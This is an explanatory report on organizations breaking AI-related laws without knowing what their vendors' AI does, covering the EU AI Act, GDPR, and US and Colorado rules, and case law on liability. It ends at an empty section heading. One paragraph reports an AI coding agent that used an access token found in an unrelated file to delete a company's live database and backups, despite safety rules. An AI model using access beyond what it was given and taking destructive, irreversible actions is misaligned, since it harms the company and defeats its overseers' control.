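# When organizations break rules because they cannot tell what their AI does

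## What does it mean to break a rule without knowing what your AI does?

Unwitting noncompliance occurs when an organization breaks a rule unintentionally because it doesn't know something about its own artificial intelligence (AI) system. Usually, a company, hospital or city buys software that contains AI and, by using it, takes on duties such as checking a hiring tool for bias or keeping patient records private. Whether it meets those duties depends on what the software does, what it is able to do and how far it acts without a person. Often the buyer doesn't know these things, and sometimes the seller doesn't either.

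The word "unwitting" describes what an organization knew, not how much blame it deserves. A firm that never opened its supplier's release notes can break a rule unwittingly and still be careless. Whether the law excuses such a firm is a separate question. The rule may be a statute, a contract or the organization's own published policy.

### Who can see what

Most organizations that use AI did not build it. The model developer trains the underlying model, a vendor sells or licenses a product built around that model, and the deployer uses the product in its own work. One company can hold two of these roles, and one product can contain parts from several vendors. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes hiring systems in which different companies supply the résumé parser, the ranking algorithm and the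 scoring model.

Model developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal evaluations. They keep much of this to themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A vendor that rents the model sends it inputs and gets outputs back but may have no insight into what happens in between, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), so the vendor may have little information to pass on.

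For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed vendors and public officials about a questionnaire that US local governments give to AI suppliers. Vendors who had built on models such as GPT-4 said they were unable, rather than unwilling, to answer questions about training data or model internals. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and some of them also admitted to withholding their own methods for fear of competitors, but a vendor cannot disclose training data it has never seen.

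The deployer knows the most about how the system is used and the least about how it works. An employer knows which job it is filling, who applied and what cut-off score it set, while the vendor can see little of this. But the employer often gets a high-level summary of the product instead of detailed documentation. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a parser that shows no bias by itself may contribute to discrimination once someone combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold. Each party may then believe that it complies even though the whole system does not. They also argue that no single party could audit the whole system even if all of them cooperated. A literature review can hardly establish that, since cooperation could include sharing the missing information. The weaker claim, that no party currently has all the information, fits what the vendors told Kuehnert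 and colleagues.

### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving it. Capability is what a system can do if someone asks it or leads it to, whether or not anyone has noticed. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. A filter that rejects every applicant above a certain age has almost no capability but complete autonomy over the rejection. A chatbot that can draft a contract or write a working program is very capable, but it has little autonomy if an employee must read each answer and copy it out by hand. AI agents tend to have both, because they plan and carry out several steps with tools and change things outside themselves.

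An AI agent's autonomy depends partly on the organization that deploys it. The same agent can do far more in a firm that gives it passwords and waives approvals than in one that does not, so a vendor's description of the product is not enough to establish how autonomous it will be. Buyers have not always asked about autonomy, either. New York City publishes an inventory of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2026) added questions about each tool's autonomy for the 2025 edition, after public feedback at library meetings in Queens.

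### Five facts a deployer may lack

A deployer may not know that AI is in use, what the system decides, how independently it acts, what it can do, or that it has changed.

The most basic of these gaps is not knowing that an AI tool is present, as happened at a hospital in Ontario. In September 2024 an AI transcription tool, Otter.ai, joined and recorded a video meeting at which doctors discussed seven patients. The hospital had never approved the tool. A doctor who had left in June 2023 had put it on his own device, and it found the meeting invitation still in his personal calendar. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), the hospital reported a breach of the province's health privacy act. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Rogue* reports that the former doctor did not know the tool had joined either.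 This is an edge case because the hospital never adopted the tool, but it still had a duty to protect the patients' information.

An organization can also know that it uses AI without knowing what the AI's decisions are based on. In 2018, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman reported on open-records requests to 42 US public agencies. According to Kuehnert and colleagues' summary, the agencies consistently lacked basic information about their systems, such as the training data or the input features behind a decision. Without this information, an agency cannot tell whether a score uses a person's age or postcode, and so cannot tell whether it discriminates.

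How independently an AI system acts can surprise even a technical company. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had an AI coding agent working in a test environment. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent hit a login problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. This took about nine seconds, and no step required human confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules but had also left within its reach a token that could delete everything. The loss was operational, but a company legally required to keep those records would have broken the law.

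An organization can fail to notice what its AI can do when a control seems to be working. Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, had set rules and confidentiality labels to keep it away from certain emails. A bug let it summarize those emails anyway if they were in the Sent or Drafts folders, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The bug came to light on January 21, 2026, and a fix followed in February. Until then, a customer unaware of the bug could have sincerely but wrongly assured an auditor that the assistant could not read those messages.

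An organization can also break a rule because of a silent update, a change to the model or its settings that the vendor makes without telling the deployer. Until February 2026, the police in Mountain View, California, used license plate cameras from the company Flock Safety, whose system reads the plates with AI. State law bars agencies from sharing plate data out of state, and the police had worked with Flock on a set-up that prohibited it. But from August to November 2024, a nationwide search setting was on for one camera, and several federal agencies used it. Flock had turned it on without the department's permission or knowledge, according to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). The police chief says in the Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026) that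 Flock also did not tell the police when the setting was turned off. All of this could happen without any change to the model that reads the plates.

### An invented case: the helpdesk that ranks applicants

One ordinary purchase can involve several of these gaps. A firm buys helpdesk software to sort and answer support requests. Its IT department reviews the product, finds nothing related to hiring, and approves it. Some months later, the vendor ships an update that adds a feature for ranking job applicants with another company's model. The release notes mention the feature, but nobody in the IT or legal department reads them. A manager with forty applications for one job notices the new button, tries it, and starts inviting the top-ranked applicants to interviews.

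The manager doesn't know how the software ranks candidates. The legal department knows the rules on hiring tools but not that the firm now has one. The vendor is unaware that this customer uses the feature on real candidates, and the model developer has probably never heard of the firm. The EU AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so a firm under that law may have acquired new duties through a software update.

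Helpdesk software that ranks applicants is a slightly odd product, chosen to make the change of purpose plain, but the feature arrives in an ordinary way. The Federation of American Scientists reports that US state and local governments acquire AI partly by renewing broader technology contracts that now include AI features. According to earlier research cited in *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of AI that public bodies buy from vendors, cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations let such features into existing systems without triggering a review. In StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026), Maine's chief information security officer, Charles Rote, says that "9 times out of 10" a buyer without a disclosure program does not know what AI its vendors use or how. His figure is an experienced official's impression, not a measurement. This evidence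 concerns public bodies, but a private firm with no procurement office is unlikely to know more about its vendors' AI.

### What unwitting noncompliance is not

The helpdesk story would be a different kind of breach if one detail changed. If the legal department knew all about the ranking feature but had never heard of any rules on hiring software, the firm would be ignorant of the law rather than of what its system does. If the IT director heard that something new had appeared and told the staff not to look into it, so that the firm could later say it did not know, that would be wilful blindness.

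An organization can break a rule deliberately, knowing what its AI does. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, of programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The software turned away more than 200 people, and the company settled in September 2023. If the accusation was right, someone at the company set those age limits and so knew what the software did.

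Real cases will not always fit these categories. A busy IT department that skips the release notes is not avoiding a fact on purpose, but one that has skipped them for three years despite repeated warnings comes close. Some people in a firm may also know what others don't. The manager in the example knows about the ranking, and whether a court would treat the firm as knowing it too is a legal question. Whatever the legal answer, the breach can be described as unwitting as long as the people responsible for complying lack the fact they need.

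The iTutorGroup case appears in *Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The study defines compliance failure as "inability or unwillingness" to follow procedures and legal requirements, and unwitting noncompliance is a form of inability. It identifies three kinds of failure from eleven past disasters and scandals. Institutional failures occur when leaders never commit to compliance. Procedural failures occur when an organization's policies do not match its procedures or training. Performance failures occur when an employee ignores a process or a machine does not work as intended.

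The helpdesk case fits this scheme badly. The ranking feature works as intended, and the manager ignores no process that anyone has explained. One could call the case procedural because the firm had no routine for checking updates, but that would leave out the vendor's role. Among the study's cases, the Boeing 737 MAX is more similar. Boeing added a flight control system without adequately informing pilots or regulators about what it did, and two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's own failings can go under the study's headings, but the deployer is more like the pilots, who operated a machine with a function that nobody had properly explained to them.

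### Why nobody can count the cases

Another of the study's cases helps explain why this kind of breach is so hard to count. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike shipped a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the problem was obvious within hours. An unlawful ranking of job applicants causes no crash, so it can go unnoticed. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes this as a general trait of current AI systems, which degrade silently when a developer would want a change to cause a visible break.

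So the known cases are the ones that happened to surface. The Ontario hospital found out because the transcription tool emailed a summary of the meeting to the participants. Had the tool sent the summary only to its account holder, the hospital might never have learned of the recording. Even after an organization discovers a breach, it may still not know the breach's size. Flock kept no records for the months in question, so it cannot determine whether the outside searches of Mountain View's data returned any license plates. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies logs as the primary source of information on how a system behaves in practice. Where logs exist, AI developers and deployers hold them, so a rejected applicant who suspects that a machine made the decision has little evidence.

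Official compliance figures do not show how often organizations break rules unknowingly. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, point out that an assessor who lacks the relevant facts will label a noncompliant system compliant, so the figures miss these violations. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a finding that only 5% of employers posted the required reports. That figure does not show how many of the rest did not realize the law covered their software and how many ignored it.

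It is also a mistake to accept claims of ignorance too readily, because "we did not know" is a convenient excuse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. Brinsa, who reports the remark, notes that no rule or court decision backs it. Ferguson was also talking about companies that make AI, which know more than their customers do, but organizations that deploy AI have the same motive to claim ignorance.

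The Mountain View case shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such a claim. The city calls the episode a failure on Flock's part and says a department audit uncovered it. The Mountain View Voice says the police discovered it after the newspaper filed a public records request, which the city says arrived during the audit. It is plausible that the police did not know about the setting, but the evidence is largely what the police and the city have said. Anyone counting unwitting breaches would have to decide whether to believe many such statements, and would miss every case that never surfaced. There is no reason to expect errors in those decisions to cancel out the missing cases.

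## Which legal duties depend on facts the buyer may not have?

Rules on AI rarely cover all software. Their duties depend on facts about the system, such as its purpose, or about the people using it, such as how much weight they give its output. An organization that lacks one of these facts cannot tell that a duty has begun. Duties under the EU AI Act depend on an unusually long series of such facts, which the helpdesk software that began ranking job applicants illustrates. Most of the Act's duties for that kind of system start only in December 2027, but firms are buying the software now.

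### How the ranking feature becomes a high-risk system

The Act covers AI systems, so someone must first establish that the software is one. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated tool meets this definition. A trained model that ranks people meets it, but a filter that rejects everyone above an age somebody typed in probably does not, because it infers nothing. Such a filter can still break discrimination law. The two tools could look identical on the manager's screen. The helpdesk feature counts as an AI system because it runs on another company's model, but the firm would have to know about the model to recognize this.

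An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It may be a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, or part of one. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) gives lifts and medical devices as examples of the products, and recruitment and insurance pricing as examples of the uses.

"Intended" here means intended by the provider, as shown in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The buyer's own plans do not count at this stage. The helpdesk vendor sells the product under its own name, so it is the provider even though another company trained the model. Once the vendor offered to rank job applicants in its release notes, the product had a recruitment purpose and the IT department's approval was out of date.

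Some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk, for example when they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. A tool that checks whether each application includes a CV might qualify. But the exception never covers a system that profiles people, which in EU law means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. Ranking forty applicants by suitability very likely counts as profiling. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect under the draft guidelines on whether a system is high-risk, so it does not help that the manager makes the final choice.

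The vendor is the first to judge whether the exception applies. It must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask. Article 6 doesn't give the deployer a right to see that reasoning. A vendor might call its feature "preparatory" and be wrong, because the model evaluates applicants in ways the vendor never examined. The deployer would need to know what the model does with each application to catch the mistake.

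### What the firm then has to do

The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act with the 2026 amendments marked. Article 26 of that text sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. The duties that matter most for the ranking feature are below, each with what a deployer must know to meet it.

| Duty under Article 26 | What the firm has to know first |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | That instructions exist and cover this feature |
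| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | Who is using the feature, and what it can and cannot do |
| Ensure that the input data under its control is relevant and representative | Which data the ranking draws on |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may endanger health, safety or rights | What normal output looks like |
| Tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system | That the system is high-risk |

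The last of these duties takes the least work to meet, since one sentence in an email would be enough, but it is easy to miss when the lawyers don't know about the feature.

Some duties have limits that protect a deployer with little information. The duty on input data applies only to the extent that the deployer controls the data, and the duty to suspend and report begins only when the deployer has "reason to consider" that there is a risk. The duties to assign oversight and to inform applicants have no such limit.

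Much of Article 26 also assumes that the firm has the instructions for use, which the provider of a high-risk system must supply. A vendor that wrongly thinks its feature is exempt may never write proper instructions, which leaves the firm without them. As an extra safeguard, public authorities may not use a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the EU database. Article 26 does not require private firms to make the same check.

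### How a buyer becomes a provider

A provider has much heavier duties than a deployer. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, write the technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

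The helpdesk firm is only a deployer, because the vendor built the ranking feature and offered it for recruitment. But the firm would become the provider just by putting its own logo on the tool for its careers page, unless a contract assigned the obligations differently.

Or suppose that the firm adjusts the ranking model to favor people who resemble its past successful hires. Under the Act, this is a substantial modification if the vendor did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. So the firm cannot tell from its own engineering work alone whether it has become a provider. It also needs to know which changes the vendor planned for in that assessment. The instructions for use must list those changes, so reading them can help.

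The change of purpose is the easiest to make by accident. Suppose the vendor's software has no ranking feature, only an assistant for summarizing support tickets, and the manager pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best ten. If that counts as modifying the assistant's intended purpose, the firm replaces the vendor as the provider of that particular system, which is now high-risk. Article 25 does not settle whether one manager's request is enough, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

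Normally the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this duty to those whose breach can lead to a fine. But the duty does not apply if the vendor clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. The firm would then have to give the authorities documentation on software whose inner workings it has never seen, without any right to the vendor's help. This is probably the worst position in which the Act can put a buyer, and on the stricter reading a manager could quickly put the firm in it.

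### Products that are for everything

A test based on intended use works well for a product that does one thing, but less well for a general-purpose AI agent. A vendor may sell such an agent for "office work", and it can draft letters, search a mailbox, screen applicants and update the payroll. If a manager tells it to fill a vacancy, it might rank the candidates as one step among many. Nobody would have chosen to use AI for ranking, and it is not obvious that anybody modified the agent's purpose.

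The European Commission proposes to determine a product's intended purpose by reading everything the vendor publishes about it together. If the vendor presents the product as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the product is high-risk. This holds especially where the product's capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. Capability therefore matters to the classification, though Article 6 never mentions it. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote them. The vendor has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials.

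This would stop a vendor from banning recruitment in its terms while promoting that use on its website. But it also makes the buyer's role depend on the vendor's advertising. In the example of the manager with forty CVs, if the vendor's marketing contradicts its ban on recruitment, the assistant was a high-risk system from the start, the vendor is its provider, and the firm has a deployer's duties. If the vendor consistently excluded recruitment in its terms and marketing, the assistant was not high-risk, and the firm may have become a provider with no right to the vendor's help. The manager did the same thing in both cases. To find out which applies, the firm would have to compare its contract with sales pages and brochures, some of them written for other customers.

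The proposal may change. The May 2026 text is a draft, and the consultation on it ran until July 23. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court might well read "intended" more narrowly. Saying that a vendor intends every use it has not ruled out is a stretch, and would make many general assistants high-risk systems. Vendors could respond with tighter exclusions, which would shift more of the burden to their customers.

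A system's autonomy has little effect on whether the EU AI Act classes it as high-risk. A system that has no material influence on a decision may be exempt, but otherwise a tool that only suggests a ranking is in the same class as an agent that sends out the rejections itself. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider autonomy when adding uses to Annex III, and Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's autonomy. A firm that misjudges its agent's autonomy will therefore usually know that the Act applies but get the oversight wrong.

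### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies to the helpdesk firm yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them a few days before that date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, gives the same dates for the high-risk rules as the regulation.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
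| February 2, 2025 | Most of the prohibited practices in Article 5 |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI for sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

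Lawmakers agreed to the delay mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards the Commission requested, on quality management.

Even after December 2027, the duties will not cover every recruitment tool. A system that was already on the market before then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, not when the firm bought it. A firm that buys the helpdesk software in 2028 could therefore owe nothing under the high-risk rules because the vendor first sold it in 2026. If the vendor then replaces the ranking model, and this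 counts as a significant design change, which is plausible but not certain, every duty in Article 26 could start to apply without the firm being told of the update. Only the vendor is sure to know both when it first sold the system and what it has changed since. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on August 2, 2030.

Some rules that depend on facts the buyer may not have already apply. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Helpdesk software is a likely place to find such a feature. A tool that scores calls for frustration may analyze the support worker's voice as well as the customer's, so an employer that thinks it is measuring customer satisfaction could be running a banned system. If the tool analyzes only the customer, the ban does not apply, but Article 50 requires the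 deployer to tell the customer about the tool. The law firm COBALT (2026) notes that the postponement did not change the August 2026 start date for Article 50's transparency duties.

The new ban on sexual images covers a deployer only if the deployer uses the system for the purpose of making such images, and the regulation's recitals expressly exclude accidental generation. The ban on inferring emotions has no such purpose clause, although the words "to infer" give a deployer some room to argue that it never meant to infer emotions.

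### When a vendor's score counts as a decision

Data protection law applied to the ranking feature from the day the manager first used it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies that sell scores could reply that they only calculate a number and their customers make the decision.

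The EU Court of Justice rejected that reply in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, had supplied a negative score on a woman who was then refused a loan. When she asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person.

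People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court reasoned, in part, that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for this information, which the lender generally does not have. The ruling allows her to ask the agency, which has it.

But the agency may not know whether the duty has begun, because that depends on what the lender does with the score. The same problem arises with the job applicants. A manager who invites the ten top-ranked people without opening the other applications draws strongly on the ranking, while one who reads all forty and then glances at the ranking probably does not. Both use the same software, and neither the vendor nor the firm's legal department can tell the two managers apart without asking them or checking records of use.

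The SCHUFA ruling does not apply straightforwardly to hiring software. SCHUFA compiled scores from its own data for its own business, while a software vendor often handles applicants' data on the employer's instructions. The employer would then normally be responsible for the decision but would lack the explanation for it. The Court also did not specify how strongly a decision must draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. A firm that wants to avoid Article 22 has to find out how much its managers rely on the scores, and a policy telling them to use their judgment is weak evidence of that.

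### A duty to find out

US health law takes a different approach by making it a duty to try to find out. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Under *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), a covered organization must make ongoing, reasonable efforts to identify patient care decision tools that use variables measuring race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds.

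The rule covers any tool that bears on clinical decisions, from software to a paper flowchart for triage, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. A hospital therefore does not first have to work out whether a tool is AI. This particular rule does not cover helpdesk software that a hospital uses to rank job applicants.

A hospital that never asks what inputs its sepsis predictor uses has broken the rule, even if none of them turn out to be objectionable. If it asks, gets no answer from the vendor and looks elsewhere, it may still have complied even if it never finds out. How much effort is reasonable depends on circumstances. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule, it mentioned the organization's size and resources and what the developer had told the organization.

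The search can also miss proxies for race. A tool that predicts medical need from past spending or postcode uses no variable that measures race, but either may correlate closely with it. The rule separately forbids discriminating through decision tools, with no exception for proxies. So a hospital could search properly, find nothing, and still be using a tool that discriminates unlawfully.

The duty to search is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider Section 1557 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of aging-services organizations. But the affected provisions are void only to the extent that they extend sex discrimination to gender identity, according to the department's June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026). The ruling does not limit the search for tools that use race, age or disability.

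However, hospitals may become able to learn less by asking, even though they would still have a duty to look. In December 2025, the federal office that certifies health software proposed dropping its requirement for "model cards", which give buyers standard information about an AI tool. The law firm Fenwick (2026) expected a final rule in August 2026 and warned that health systems would lose that information.

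### Colorado's retreat

Colorado also passed a law that would have made deployers investigate their systems, but repealed it before it took effect. The 2024 act would have required reasonable care and annual impact assessments, and its replacement drops both, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

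Colorado's new law depends on how a tool is actually used, whereas the EU's depends on its intended use. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), duties begin when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person in areas such as employment, lending and housing. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people. The bill lists "customer service triage" among the routine processes it excludes. It therefore doesn't cover the helpdesk software while it sorts support requests, but does once the manager uses it to choose whom to interview. The firm must then tell applicants about the tool beforehand and, within thirty days of rejecting someone, explain what part the tool played.

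General-purpose chatbots that provide information to consumers can be exempt from the law, but as in the EU draft, a disclaimer alone is not enough. The chatbot's usage policy must prohibit using it for consequential decisions, and no one can have marketed, configured or intended it for that use. The bill refers to what "a person" intends, so the intentions of a manager at the buyer's company could count. The buyer could then lose the exemption even if the vendor changed nothing.

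The bill is much more lenient than the health rule towards a deployer that lacks information. A rejected applicant can ask for the tool's name and version and the kinds of personal data it used, but the deployer has to supply only what the developer has passed on. The developer must say if it is withholding something the deployer needs, but the deployer has no duty to press for it. The developer's own disclosure duties apply only if it sold, marketed or configured the tool for such decisions. If the manager pastes CVs into a general assistant that nobody sold for hiring, the firm may owe notices to forty people even though the vendor owes it no documentation.

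Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the organization sixty days to fix a violation if that seems possible, but can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. A firm that did not realize it was using such a tool would therefore usually get time to fix the violation. It is less clear how the firm could do so for applicants it rejected months earlier without telling them about the ranking.

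## Does not knowing excuse the organization?

Whether ignorance excuses an organization depends mainly on what the other side has to prove. Suppose the helpdesk tool ranks women below equally qualified men and nobody at the firm knows. The firm's position differs under the three main legal standards.

| Standard | What a claimant has to prove | Position of the helpdesk firm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability regardless of knowledge | The ranking shut out women at a higher rate than men | Liable, unless it can justify the ranking |
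| Negligence | A careful firm would have checked and prevented the harm | Liable if it skipped those checks |
| Knowledge or intent | The firm knew what the ranking did, or meant it to happen | Not liable, unless it avoided finding out on purpose |

### Liability whatever the organization knew

US employment law applied the first standard to purchased selection tools long before AI. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two commercially available aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black candidates at a much higher rate than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a practice that looks neutral has unequal effects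 and the employer cannot justify it.

The employer's main defense is to prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Ignorance may hurt the employer here, because it will struggle to prove this without knowing what its ranking measures, which only the vendor may know.

Some states have passed laws that bar organizations from blaming their software for discrimination. Since October 1, 2026, an employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing to its use of an automated tool, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The state's civil rights commission or a court may still consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and how good the testing was, and what the employer did about the results, according to the business association CBIA's guide to the law, *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*. But *AI Hiring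 Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) notes that they don't have to, so even good testing does not guarantee protection. The Colorado General Assembly has passed a similar rule for decisions made from January 2027.

US federal policy, however, has moved away from disparate impact liability. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close pending disparate impact charges by the end of September 2025. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed to delete its own disparate impact rule.

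None of this repealed the underlying employment law, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. Illinois has banned AI with discriminatory effects in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Mills. But an agency that pursues only intentional discrimination has in practice adopted the third standard, under which an employer has a good defense if it doesn't know what its tool does.

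### What the organization should have found out

To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the organization took less care than a reasonable organization would have, and that this led to foreseeable harm. An organization that made sensible checks and still missed the problem is not negligent.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, shows the standard where it is easiest to apply. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page on the same website with the correct policy.

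Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not have to find that anyone at the airline knew about the chatbot's wrong answer. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was.

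The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline could have caught the error without the vendor's help by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own published policy. Buyers of AI often need facts that are not on their own website, and in those cases the question is whether they asked the vendor for them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of not asking. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When the software matched a customer to a photo on the company's watchlist, it sent an alert to employees' phones, and for most people on the list the instruction was to approach them and ask them to leave. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) made these allegations about the two vendors that supplied the software:

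- Rite Aid did not ask the first vendor whether, or how far, anyone had tested the software's accuracy, and it did not obtain any test results.
- The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for "any false identification or misidentification".
- Rite Aid ran a pilot in a small number of stores but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong.
- When Rite Aid switched to the second vendor, it again neither sought nor received any evidence of accuracy. That vendor's alerts carried a warning that the match was only probable.

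The company also had its own warning signs. According to the complaint, the software produced over 900 alerts for one person's photo within five days, in more than 130 stores across the country. In another case, employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a photo that they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Rite Aid required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but they did not do this for about two thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, so the company could not calculate an error rate.

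The FTC alleged that Rite Aid "was aware or should have been aware" of the many false matches, so the agency did not have to settle what anyone at head office knew. It argued that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, and a company can fail to do that whether or not it knows about the harm.

Rite Aid settled without a court ruling on the allegations, though it said it "fundamentally" disagreed with those about face recognition. According to the FTC, the settlement, which needed court approval, banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. In advice to other businesses, the FTC said Rite Aid would need solid proof of accuracy before using any such system again. That requirement makes the buyer responsible for obtaining evidence, but a settlement binds only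 the company that signs it.

### When the law requires knowledge or intent

Some rules, such as bans on intentional discrimination and many criminal laws, apply only to those who knew what they were doing or intended it. A firm that honestly does not know its tool ranks women lower does not break such a rule by using the tool.

An organization has no mind of its own, though, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. In the helpdesk example, the manager knows about the ranking and the legal department knows the rules on hiring tools. A US federal appeals court dealt with a similar split in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where the bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. On that approach, the helpdesk firm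 would count as knowing about both the ranking and the rules. Other courts have been warier. In a 2010 case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to add up employees' innocent knowledge this way.

Courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out a test for it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. A Hong Kong company had copied a competitor's fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. Under the test, a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes that a fact very probably exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

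The IT director who hears about a new ranking feature and tells the staff not to look into it could well meet this test. A department that never reads release notes does not meet it, because it has no belief about what they contain. A buyer that fails to ask a vendor about accuracy doesn't meet it either, unless it already suspects the answer. Many cases fall between honest ignorance and wilful blindness, and a rule that requires knowledge excuses all of them. It is also difficult to prove what somebody believed without evidence such as an incriminating email.

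### The vendor's model and the employer's settings

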